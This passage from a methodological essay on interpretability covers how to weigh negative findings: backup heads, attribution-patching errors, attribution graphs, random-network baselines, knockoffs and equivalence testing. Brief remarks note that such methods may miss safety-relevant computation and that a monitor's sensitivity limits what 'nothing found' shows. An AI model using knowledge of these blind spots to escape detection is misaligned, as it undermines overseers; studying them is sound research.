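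We can reasonably conclude that these 22 heads together don't form a circuit that helps the model on this text, but some of them might help while others do more harm. GPT-2 small has two heads that push strongly against the correct name, and removing such a head together with a useful one could leave the answer unchanged.

Each test compared the candidate with only five random groups. A candidate no different from a random group would still do more damage than any of the five about one time in six. The paper's stronger claims therefore rest on the size of the differences relative to a spread estimated from just five values.

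### Fast estimates that miss important parts

Even removing parts one at a time can take too much compute in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Patching each one would take a separate run.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each activation. The estimate is

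$$\text{effect} \approx (n' - n)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n},$$

where $n$ is the original activation, $n'$ is its replacement and $L$ is the outcome. This works well if the outcome changes in a roughly straight line between the two. Kramár and colleagues found two common ways in which it gives false negatives.

One is saturation. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words, and one word's share is $1/(1+e^{-s})$ for some score $s$. At $s = 6$ the share is 99.8%, and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0025. If patching changes the score to $-2$, the share falls to 12%. The true drop is 88 percentage points, but the estimate is $8 \times 0.0025 = 0.02$, or 2 points.

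The other is cancellation. Suppose an activation raises the outcome by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the method overestimates the indirect part by 10%, its estimate of the total effect is $1.0 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues deal with saturation by recalculating the attention exactly and estimating only what follows. They deal with cancellation by repeating the estimate with each layer's contribution to the backward pass switched off in turn, then averaging the sizes of the results. In one test on Pythia-12B, the attention correction produced most of the improvement.

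Researchers often use actual patching to check the parts with the largest estimates. This catches false positives but not false negatives, because they don't check parts with estimates near zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random subsets of the unchecked parts, which lets them put a statistical limit on the size of any effects they missed.

Later methods target the extra computation more carefully. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) gives each estimate a reliability score and corrects only the doubtful ones, using information about how the curve bends. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error in its test on GPT-2, so measuring a few components exactly can make the estimates much more accurate.

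These corrections bring the estimate closer to the true effect of patching one part, but they don't solve the problem of redundancy. In the two-head example, the true effect of patching head A is zero.

### When the search finds no circuit

Removing parts tests a circuit that someone has already proposed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead looked for circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku without choosing a mechanism in advance. They used attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in a companion paper and apply to a smaller, 18-layer model.

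To make a graph, the researchers replace the model's MLP neurons with 30 million latents from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the output of the MLP layers. The graph shows which latents were active on a given prompt and how strongly each contributed to later latents and to the answer. The researchers remove the minor contributions, group latents with similar meanings and test their account by changing activations in the original model.

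For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" latents activating "Texas" latents, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". Almost every prompt they investigated had several parallel routes. Blocking one may therefore leave the answer unchanged even if the model normally uses that route.

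The researchers say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the method leaves out so much, its failure on the other three-quarters is not evidence that the model had no circuit for those prompts.

One omission is whatever the latents fail to reproduce. The researchers add this difference back as "error nodes" so that the replacement gives the same output as the original model. An error node shows that some influence passed through that point, but nobody can interpret what it carried. If the crucial step is in an error node, the graph won't explain that step.

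The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to one word instead of another. This hid an important step when the model gave the French opposite of "petit" (small). The latents for "opposite" seemed to help activate those for "large" mainly by changing where heads attended. The graph couldn't show that connection, and the researchers call the case a kind of counterexample to their method.

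The tests are also limited because the researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some of the effects they see in those layers will agree with the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

### A plan for a rhyme

In the same study, the researchers found a mechanism they hadn't expected. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

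The researchers found latents for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise. A language model produces one token at a time, so it could write most of the line freely and look for a rhyme only at the end.

Suppressing the latents for "rabbit" made the model write towards "habit" instead, with different words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, adding latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that the model can choose a final word in advance and write towards it.

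The planning would have been easy to miss, because the same change had no effect on the final word when the researchers made it at other positions in the couplet. Someone who tested only the last few words could have run the intervention correctly, seen no effect and reported no planning.

Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that the dictionary may lack latents for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. If the model did plan every time, the search would have a sensitivity of about 50%. At that sensitivity, finding nothing in a poem would lower a 50% probability of planning only to about 33%. The researchers also cite earlier work that found no evidence of planning in small models and tentative signs that larger ones look ahead more. The poem result doesn't overturn the negative finding in small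 models, because it comes from a different and more capable model.

They apply the same caution to safety. They think their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, and that finding no problem would justify only "a very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous.

### What an efficient search cannot guarantee

Better tools may reveal more circuits, but the search for them also has mathematical limits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied these limits in multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of neurons without attention. Language models contain them as MLP layers.

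They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a circuit of at most a given size can, on its own, reproduce a network's output on a given input. No method can solve this problem efficiently for every network unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (P = NP), which most computer scientists doubt. Finding a circuit that works on all possible inputs is harder still. Limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the difficulty, and neither do several standard kinds of approximation.

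This makes "no circuit found" harder to support than "circuit found". Anyone can check a proposed small circuit by running it and looking at its output, but a claim that no small circuit exists may have no short proof, and the obvious way to test it is to go through every combination of parts.

Some weaker problems are easy, such as finding a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one part whose removal breaks it. One can remove parts from the whole network, in any order, until the output changes, then restore the last part removed. The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary parts, and removing parts in a different order may give a different circuit.

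In the two-head example, removing A first changes nothing, so A stays out. Removing B then breaks the answer, so B stays in. Starting with B gives the opposite result. Either circuit works, but neither shows that the model has two ways to produce the answer. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a well-known automated method also removes one component at a time when the effect is small, and argue that the method is better suited to this easier problem than to finding a circuit with no unnecessary parts.

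They also studied redundancy directly, asking whether someone can remove any combination of parts from a given list, up to a certain size, without changing the output. This question is hard to answer in general but manageable when the list is short. Ten parts have only 1,024 combinations, so a researcher with ten suspected backups can test every combination.

These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works on every network, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to search. The hardest networks may be artificial ones that encode difficult logic puzzles, while training may produce more regular structures. Adolfi and colleagues show that some of the hard problems translate into a standard logic problem that programs often solve well in practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

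Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but say the evidence so far is against it. Current methods often give conflicting results, and some of the circuits they find don't reproduce the model's behaviour. These results depend on the methods as well as the networks, so they don't settle how hard a given network is to search. Researchers can learn more by testing a method on a behaviour whose circuit in that network they already understand, including its backups, and seeing how much of the circuit the method recovers.

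## Fifth step: check that a stronger instrument's find is real

A new tool may seem to detect structure that isn't there, which can lead people to drop a correct negative finding. Some researchers think such false positives are a bigger problem in interpretability than trusting negative findings for too long.

Suppose an old search with sensitivity $s$ found nothing, and a newer tool now reports the feature. The new tool has sensitivity $s'$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the probability that it reports a feature that is absent. If the old search never gives false alarms and the two err independently, the odds that the feature is present are

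$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times (1-s) \times \frac{s'}{f},$$

where $p$ is the probability before either search. The table gives the resulting probability for $p = 0.5$ and $s' = 0.9$.

| False-alarm rate of the new tool | Old search had 50% sensitivity | Old search had 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 47% |
| 30% | 60% | 13% |
| 90% | 33% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the new tool reports features equally often whether or not they exist, so a positive result is no evidence that a feature exists. To find out which row a tool belongs in, researchers need to run it where they know there is nothing to find.

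### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In the best-known test of this kind, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. They reported the test in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a 2009 poster that they later published as a paper.

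A scan of this type contains about 130,000 small volumes called voxels. The analysis tests whether each voxel's signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods. Bennett and colleagues used a threshold of one in a thousand and ignored clusters of fewer than three voxels. They found an active cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

With 130,000 tests at that threshold, noise alone will push about 130 voxels past it on average. When the researchers applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained. Many published studies had skipped this step. In *NeuroImage*, 74% of the relevant 2008 papers used a correction, as did 60% to 75% in four other journals.

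Corrections can remove false positives, but they also make a search less sensitive, so it misses more real effects. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which here lowers the threshold from one in a thousand to about four in ten million. If a real effect averages four standard errors above zero, the uncorrected test would detect it about 82% of the time and the corrected test about 17%. Bennett and colleagues warn that Bonferroni may be too strict for brain scans and recommend milder corrections.

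### Dead salmons in neural networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a deeper form. It calls a result a dead salmon when a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It cites probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and several other methods that have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

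This is a serious objection to treating every new positive finding as a correction. If a method gives plausible explanations of random networks, a plausible explanation of a trained one is weak evidence. But the list doesn't show how often published claims about trained networks are false, just as a list of famous reversals in biology doesn't give a failure rate.

The paper's example uses BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but it doesn't explain away the probe's success. The probe succeeds because even random weights usually give "terrible" and "wonderful" different activations, which it can learn to tell apart.

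The remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. If $B$ random networks go through the same analysis and $k$ of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, since $1/21 \approx 0.048$. With 100 random networks, the results were as follows:

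- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers did significantly better.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M.** This test randomised the layers but kept the trained word vectors with which the model starts. A probe on these vectors alone already explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. After random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers improved it slightly, and by the end the difference from random layers was clear.

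Unlike a dead fish, a random network carries information about its input. A successful probe therefore refutes the earlier finding that "these activations hold no information about parts of speech", even if probes of random networks do equally well. It refutes the claim that "training built no representation of parts of speech here" only if it does better than those probes. The paper makes a similar point about the outer layers of BERT, where much of the information comes directly from the words.

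Failing to beat random networks is also a negative finding, and the comparison has limited sensitivity too. In the sentiment test, the trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so a larger sample might show a real difference.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers it a more fundamental problem that several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. Suppose two parts of a network, A and B, each copy the same input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B or both gives the right output every time. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since A alone and B alone are the same size. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1 where the circuit containing only B predicts 0, which rules out that circuit. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A. Here the right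 interventions are obvious, but in a large network researchers don't know in advance which ones will distinguish the explanations.

### Control tasks for probes

Random networks test whether training matters, and control tasks test how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word a random label from the 45 they used for parts of speech. "Cat" might get label 17 and keep it in every sentence. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

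They tried this on ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do almost equally well on parts of speech. But the one with 1,000 hidden neurons does nearly as well on arbitrary labels, so its high score is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

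Other researchers have disputed how to interpret selectivity. Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task doesn't resemble real language, because its random labels ignore context, while a word such as "run" can be a noun or a verb depending on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes were given activations from a random network instead of a trained one. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. A low value may mean only that the activations make individual words easy to recognise, and they could still represent grammar too.

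Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents them as a baseline for probes. They are useful for questioning a positive result, but a probe's failure on a control task doesn't show that the property is absent.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

For their random baselines, Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model and randomised the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights and 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

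For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 latents and had a language model describe what activated each one. The language model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the researchers also fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent meaning. Those scores were close to chance, so the test can detect when there is nothing to describe.

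The scores are probably high because text has a structure that random networks preserve. A rare word such as "serendipitous" gets roughly similar activations each time, even with random weights. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent for it, and the description "the word *serendipitous*" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues accept that such a latent may faithfully describe the little that a random network does, but it would be a mistake to credit the latent to training.

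Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words, and this did separate the trained networks from the random ones. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract properties, while most latents in random networks stayed tied to one or a few words. The description scores separated the networks better in small models than in large ones, and earlier researchers had found clear differences in one-layer models and in models trained on chess.

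This matters when an earlier study found no feature for an abstract property. If someone later reports a latent for deception, an accurate description of it isn't enough to overturn the earlier result, because the latent might respond only to the word "lie". A random network would be much less likely to produce a latent that is active on many differently worded deceptions.

### Knockoffs

A dictionary may have tens of thousands of latents, so some will correlate with any property by chance, as the salmon's voxels did. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) adapted a statistical method that limits the share of finds that are false. The method generates an artificial copy of each latent, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real latents but no connection of their own with the property.

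1. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in one layer of Pythia-70M and recorded them on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative.
2. A single classifier learned to predict the label from all 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs.
3. Each latent received a score $W$, the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. A useless latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents with $W \le -t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones have $W \ge t$.

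The method uses the smallest threshold $t$ at which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{W \le -t\}}{\#\{W \ge t\}} \le 0.1.$$

In this case $t$ was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. At most 11 latents can have scored $-0.158$ or lower, because a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

The 10% limit is an average over repeated uses of the method, so this list could contain more than 10% false finds. The limit also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate real latents. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a bell-shaped distribution, but real latents are often exactly zero.

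Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% don't. The second claim is a label of absence, and the method doesn't support it. Knockoffs limit false finds but give no guarantee about misses. For example, if two latents carry the same information, the classifier may give one of them all the weight, and the other will fail the test.

Passing the test also doesn't show that a latent affects the model's behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Ablating the latent that a statistical method had ranked first barely changed this, while ablating the one it had ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They chose the example after seeing the results, but the wider results are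 consistent with it. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, predictions of whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the output were correct in 91% to 97% of cases when based on the model's gradients, but in only 17% to 35% when based on a probe.

### When any algorithm fits any network

An intervention seems to offer stronger evidence than a correlation, but a researcher can make that test too easy as well. For example, a researcher might claim that a network follows a particular algorithm to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The algorithm might keep one variable, which records whether the sentence named the giver first or second. The researcher patches the activations thought to hold this variable, and if the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts, the network matches the algorithm.

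The variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so the researcher first trains an alignment map. The map converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable, and converts them back after patching. Researchers normally allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

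They proved that a perfect match then exists between any network and any algorithm, given five conditions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can;
- every layer gives different inputs different activations;
- every layer has activations that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons to accommodate the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

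Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a flexible enough map can compute what the algorithm would do and output activations that make the network give that answer. The map does the computation, and the network only has to be able to produce the answer.

In experiments on the name task, flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. They matched it less well to two small trained models that had never learned the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map gave an almost perfect match at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training.

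Requiring the map to be linear makes the claim meaningful again, because a linear map can fail and does fail on untrained networks. But this requirement assumes that networks store information linearly, and when they don't, a linear map will miss a real variable. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and know of no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be.

A workable compromise is to fix the family of maps in advance, try it on untrained copies of the network too, and count only how much better the trained network scores. That would correctly give the flexible maps no credit here, since random networks already scored 100%. Testing the map on new kinds of input would also help, because the theorem doesn't cover inputs the map wasn't built for. New examples of the same kind are not enough, since Sutter and colleagues scored their maps on held-out examples and the random networks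 still passed.

An old negative such as "no linear map matches this algorithm" therefore survives the news that a flexible map does.

### A search for reasoning features

False positives can also lead researchers to publish new negatives. Language models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, and several groups have reported latents for this kind of reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested such latents and judged none of them genuine. The version of their paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has the title *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

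They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it is active mainly on text that involves reasoning, stays inactive on ordinary text that merely contains phrases such as "therefore", and stays active when someone rewords the reasoning.

To find candidates, they compared worked solutions and explanations with ordinary web text. They ranked latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between a latent's average activation on the two kinds of text divided by the typical spread of its activations, and kept the top 100. They did this in 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a reasoning dataset.

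For each candidate latent, they found the words in the reasoning text that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text. They tried several ways of inserting them, such as putting three words at the start or scattering them throughout, and classified the latent by its strongest response. The table shows the two extremes among the main results, both from layer 22 with the same set of mathematics problems.

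| Response to the inserted words | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Large ($d$ of at least 0.8) | 23 | 63 |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 6 | 9 |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 16 | 18 |
| Negligible or not significant | 55 | 10 |

The inserted words thus triggered between 45% and 90% of the candidates, but this includes small responses. At $d = 0.2$, two bell curves still overlap by about 92%. Taking the strongest of several responses also makes a latent more likely to count as weakly triggered by chance. In the 14 main configurations, between 23% and 66% of the candidates had a large response, so a few words can still switch on many latents.

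Next, Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of the remaining latents from each main configuration, 248 in all. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, generated a hypothesis about what each latent responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that was meant to activate the latent, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opens with "Okay, the biggest issue". The other was a rewording of real reasoning that was meant to leave it inactive. The model had up to ten rounds to produce three successes of each kind. Based on all the evidence, it then classified none of the latents as genuine, with high confidence in 236 cases.

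The false positives are the stronger part of this evidence. If a latent is strongly active on a complaint about a coffee machine, "reasoning" is a poor name for it. The misses are weaker evidence, because latents often fail on reworded examples of concepts they seem to represent, as Tian and colleagues and Huang and colleagues found. A latent that stays active on 90% of rewordings would still miss at least three out of 30 independent ones about 59% of the time, and a model that searches for misses should find them sooner. Putting a latent for something uncontroversial, such as French, through the same ten rounds would be a useful positive control.

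### Which absence the reasoning result supports

This evidence supports only one of the five meanings of "no feature for X", which is "no latent stands for X", and only for the candidates tested. It doesn't show that a linear probe would fail or that the models don't use reasoning.

Ma and colleagues themselves give a theoretical reason a dictionary could miss reasoning that is present. They model the activations as a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus a part that varies with the reasoning and is spread over many directions. The penalty on active latents shrinks every coordinate by a fixed amount. Suppose the cue and the varying part are equally strong, and the penalty subtracts a quarter of that strength from each coordinate. The cue keeps 75% of its strength. If the varying part is spread over 100 directions, each coordinate is so small that their formula allows at most 1.4% of its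 squared strength to survive on average. With 16 directions, the limit is 48%. A dictionary that contains all the right directions may therefore still miss the reasoning while recording the cue.

They also steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidates and describe the effect as minimal or slightly harmful. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one latent and to 20.2% with another. With drops this large, the experiment can't be used as evidence that the directions have no effect. The drops don't show that the latents represent reasoning either, since pushing activations far outside their normal range can damage almost any ability.

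According to Ma and colleagues, earlier studies that reported reasoning features selected latents by a similar comparison of texts or by their links to reasoning vocabulary, and found that steering some of them made models reason at greater length or with more confidence. Both sets of results can be true, because the new work casts doubt on the name the earlier studies gave these latents, not on the steering effects. If a latent represents the word "wait", strengthening it may make a model write "wait" more often and so continue for longer, even if the latent doesn't represent the act of reconsidering.

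More specific searches have done better. In the Sokoban agent, Bush and colleagues looked for planned moves on particular squares, not for a general planning feature. "Reasoning" covers so many activities that even a model that reasons well may have no single variable for it.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings they studied. They don't rule out latents that mix verbal cues with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many latents or stored nonlinearly. A later study that found any of these would not contradict them.

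### When a new positive should replace an old negative

A new positive result should replace an old negative one only if both concern the same claim. Finding information about X with a probe doesn't refute the claim that the network makes no use of X, and finding it with a flexible map doesn't refute a claim about linear maps. The results must also come from the same network, layer and kind of input, because otherwise both can be correct.

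The find should also beat the right baseline by a clear margin. For a claim about what a network learned, the baseline is the same analysis run on networks with random weights. If the researchers tried many latents, layers or descriptions, they should correct for the number of tries or confirm the result on new data.

Researchers should check that the instrument has found the property itself and not the cue most likely to be mistaken for it. They can present each without the other, as Ma and colleagues did. If the claim is that the model uses the property, an intervention should have the specific effect predicted, and random changes of the same size should not. The effect should also hold in more than one setting. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, reproduced basic steering with a Llama model but found that the results depended heavily on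 the layer, the strength of the change and the context.

A find can be real even if the old instrument can't confirm it, so requiring that confirmation would be too strict. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), who argue for stating interpretability claims in causal terms, give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and a researcher can distinguish them only with a magnet. To check the magnet's result, the researcher can test whether it attracts the unmagnetised filing in the same way.

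Ideally, the new result also explains why the old search failed. The Othello reversal does this, because the new labels show why linear probes for colour had failed. It also meets the other conditions. If a new positive result meets the other conditions but nobody can explain the old failure, the careful course is to mark the old negative result as disputed and repeat both searches on the same network.

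## Sixth step: report a negative finding and decide what may rest on it

People can easily keep repeating a claim such as "the network has no feature for X" after they have forgotten how the search was done, as happened with the name "free nerve ending". Researchers who report a negative finding can prevent this by stating what they looked for, how well their method could have detected it, and which later result would prove them wrong.

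### Upper limits in physics

When physicists look for an effect and don't find it, they usually report how large it could still be. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment, a tank of liquid xenon deep underground, looks for WIMPs, hypothetical particles that may make up dark matter. In results published in 2025, from 280 days of data, the collaboration found no more events than it expected from known sources such as radioactivity. For a WIMP with a mass of 40 GeV, about 43 times that of a proton, it reported that the cross-section (a measure of how readily the WIMP hits a proton or neutron) is below $2.2 \times 10^{-48}$ square centimetres at 90% confidence. Roughly, a larger cross-section would have produced a stronger signal than the one observed at least nine times in ten. WIMPs with a smaller cross-section could still exist.

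The collaboration also reported the limit it would typically expect to set if there were no WIMPs, $5.1 \times 10^{-48}$. The actual limit was tighter partly by luck, which readers can see only by comparing the two. To guard against bias, the collaboration mixed artificial events into the data and removed them late in the analysis. Such events can also serve as a positive control, because an analysis that rejects them would probably reject real ones too.

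The detector's first results, published in 2023, set a limit of $9.2 \times 10^{-48}$ for a slightly lighter particle. The new limit is stricter but consistent with the old one, and a discovery just below the new limit would be consistent with both.

Researchers can do the same for a behaviour in a network. If a search covers $N$ independent inputs, catches each instance with probability $s$ and finds none, then at 95% confidence the true rate is below about

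$$\frac{3}{sN}.$$

This is the rule of three, corrected for sensitivity. Suppose a monitor finds nothing in 30,000 conversations, and it caught 60% of the cases researchers had planted to test it. The limit would be one conversation in 6,000. Without the correction, it would wrongly be one in 10,000.

### Equivalence testing

An ablation usually measures the size of a change instead of counting instances. Researchers often report that the change was "not statistically significant", which means only that the data are compatible with no effect, though the data may be just as compatible with a large one.

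Equivalence testing asks whether the effect is smaller than a chosen size. The researcher first picks a margin $\Delta$, the smallest effect that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out effects of that size or larger in either direction. Drug regulators use this approach to decide whether a generic drug delivers nearly the same dose as the original. The usual method consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. An effect passes both if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin:

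$$-\Delta < \bar d - 1.645\,\text{SE} \quad \text{and} \quad \bar d + 1.645\,\text{SE} < \Delta.$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average change, and SE is its standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of measurements.

Suppose that removing an attention head lowers the correct word's logit by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 between prompts, and that the researcher chose a margin of 0.1. The table shows what the researcher could conclude from different numbers of prompts. All the figures are invented.

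| Prompts | 90% interval for the drop | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be smaller than 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.11 to 0.19 | No | No |
| 900 | −0.01 to 0.09 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.03 to 0.05 | Yes | Yes |

With 100 prompts, "no significant effect" is true but gives very little information. With 10,000, the effect is real but too small to matter by the researcher's own standard. That standard determines the outcome, so the researcher should set it before seeing the data and explain the choice.

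Even a convincing equivalence test shows only that the ablation had a negligible effect. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%. With a margin of 10% and enough sentences, they could have shown that the drop was negligible. They would still have been wrong to conclude that the heads did nothing, because the backup heads were compensating.

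### Rewriting "no feature for X"

A more useful version of the sentence "Model M has no feature for sarcasm" might read as follows. The model and all the numbers are invented.

> In March 2026 we searched layers 10 and 20 of Model M (version 1.2) for a latent that is active on sarcastic sentences and inactive on sincere ones. We used one sparse autoencoder per layer, each with 65,000 latents, and 4,000 English product reviews, half of them sarcastic. We tested single latents and pairs under three definitions of sarcasm. None scored above 0.70 at telling sarcastic reviews from sincere ones. Guessing would score 0.50, and we had set the threshold at 0.90 in advance. The same search found latents for 57 of 60 control concepts that occur at least once in 10,000 tokens, and for 11 of 30 rarer ones. We estimate that sarcasm occurs about once in 50,000 tokens. A linear probe on the same activations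 scored 0.93. We did not test other languages or whether the model uses this information.

Readers can now see that a latent in the same dictionary that scored 0.95 on the same reviews would contradict the claim, while one in layer 30 or in a larger dictionary would only make the finding less important. The model's version and the date matter because developers may change a model without changing its name.

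The controls also show that this negative finding is weak. Sarcasm is one of the rarer concepts, for which the search had a sensitivity of only about 37%. If a sarcasm latent had an even chance of existing before the search, it still has a 39% chance afterward. Averaging all 90 controls would have given a sensitivity of 76% and a remaining chance of about 20%.

From a short summary such as "We found no latent for sarcasm in two layers, but a linear probe detects it there," readers learn what is present as well as what is missing. Kruger's criteria similarly let anatomists recognise a free nerve ending mostly by features they could see.

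### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask researchers to state what has to be true for their evidence to support a causal claim. They borrow the practice from economics, where researchers call such conditions identification assumptions. Their proposal has five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
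2. If it claims a cause, name the strategy for establishing it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would follow if the key assumptions failed.

This applies to negative findings too. Lin and Liu point out that ablation may have no effect even when a network has a representation, because the network spreads it widely. To conclude from a failed ablation that a network doesn't use X, a researcher has to assume that the ablation removed all of X, that nothing else compensated, that the test inputs require X, and that the outcome measure can detect its loss. A negative finding can also depend on the dictionary. Lin and Liu cite experiments in which about a third of the latents in a larger sparse autoencoder were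 absent from a smaller one trained on the same data, which is a good reason to report a dictionary's size.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to show that researchers rarely state their assumptions. None had a section devoted to assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. Five treated a measure, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without explaining why it supported the claim. Three more did this in part. In a second audit, of 30 papers, two coders again found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 papers relied on such a measure, depending on how the researchers settled the coders' disagreements.

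The second audit's zero is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they would very likely have missed a section in the main text. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the audit covers only the most visible part of a paper, but they treat the zero out of 30 as a robust finding. The first audit did search the main texts, but its ten papers were chosen by hand. Even if the sample had been random, a zero out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

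They are also too hard on Wang and colleagues, who they say never considered parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues tested for them by searching for backup heads. But the case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on these counts. A more practical objection, which Lin and Liu accept, is that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate.

### Negative findings in system cards

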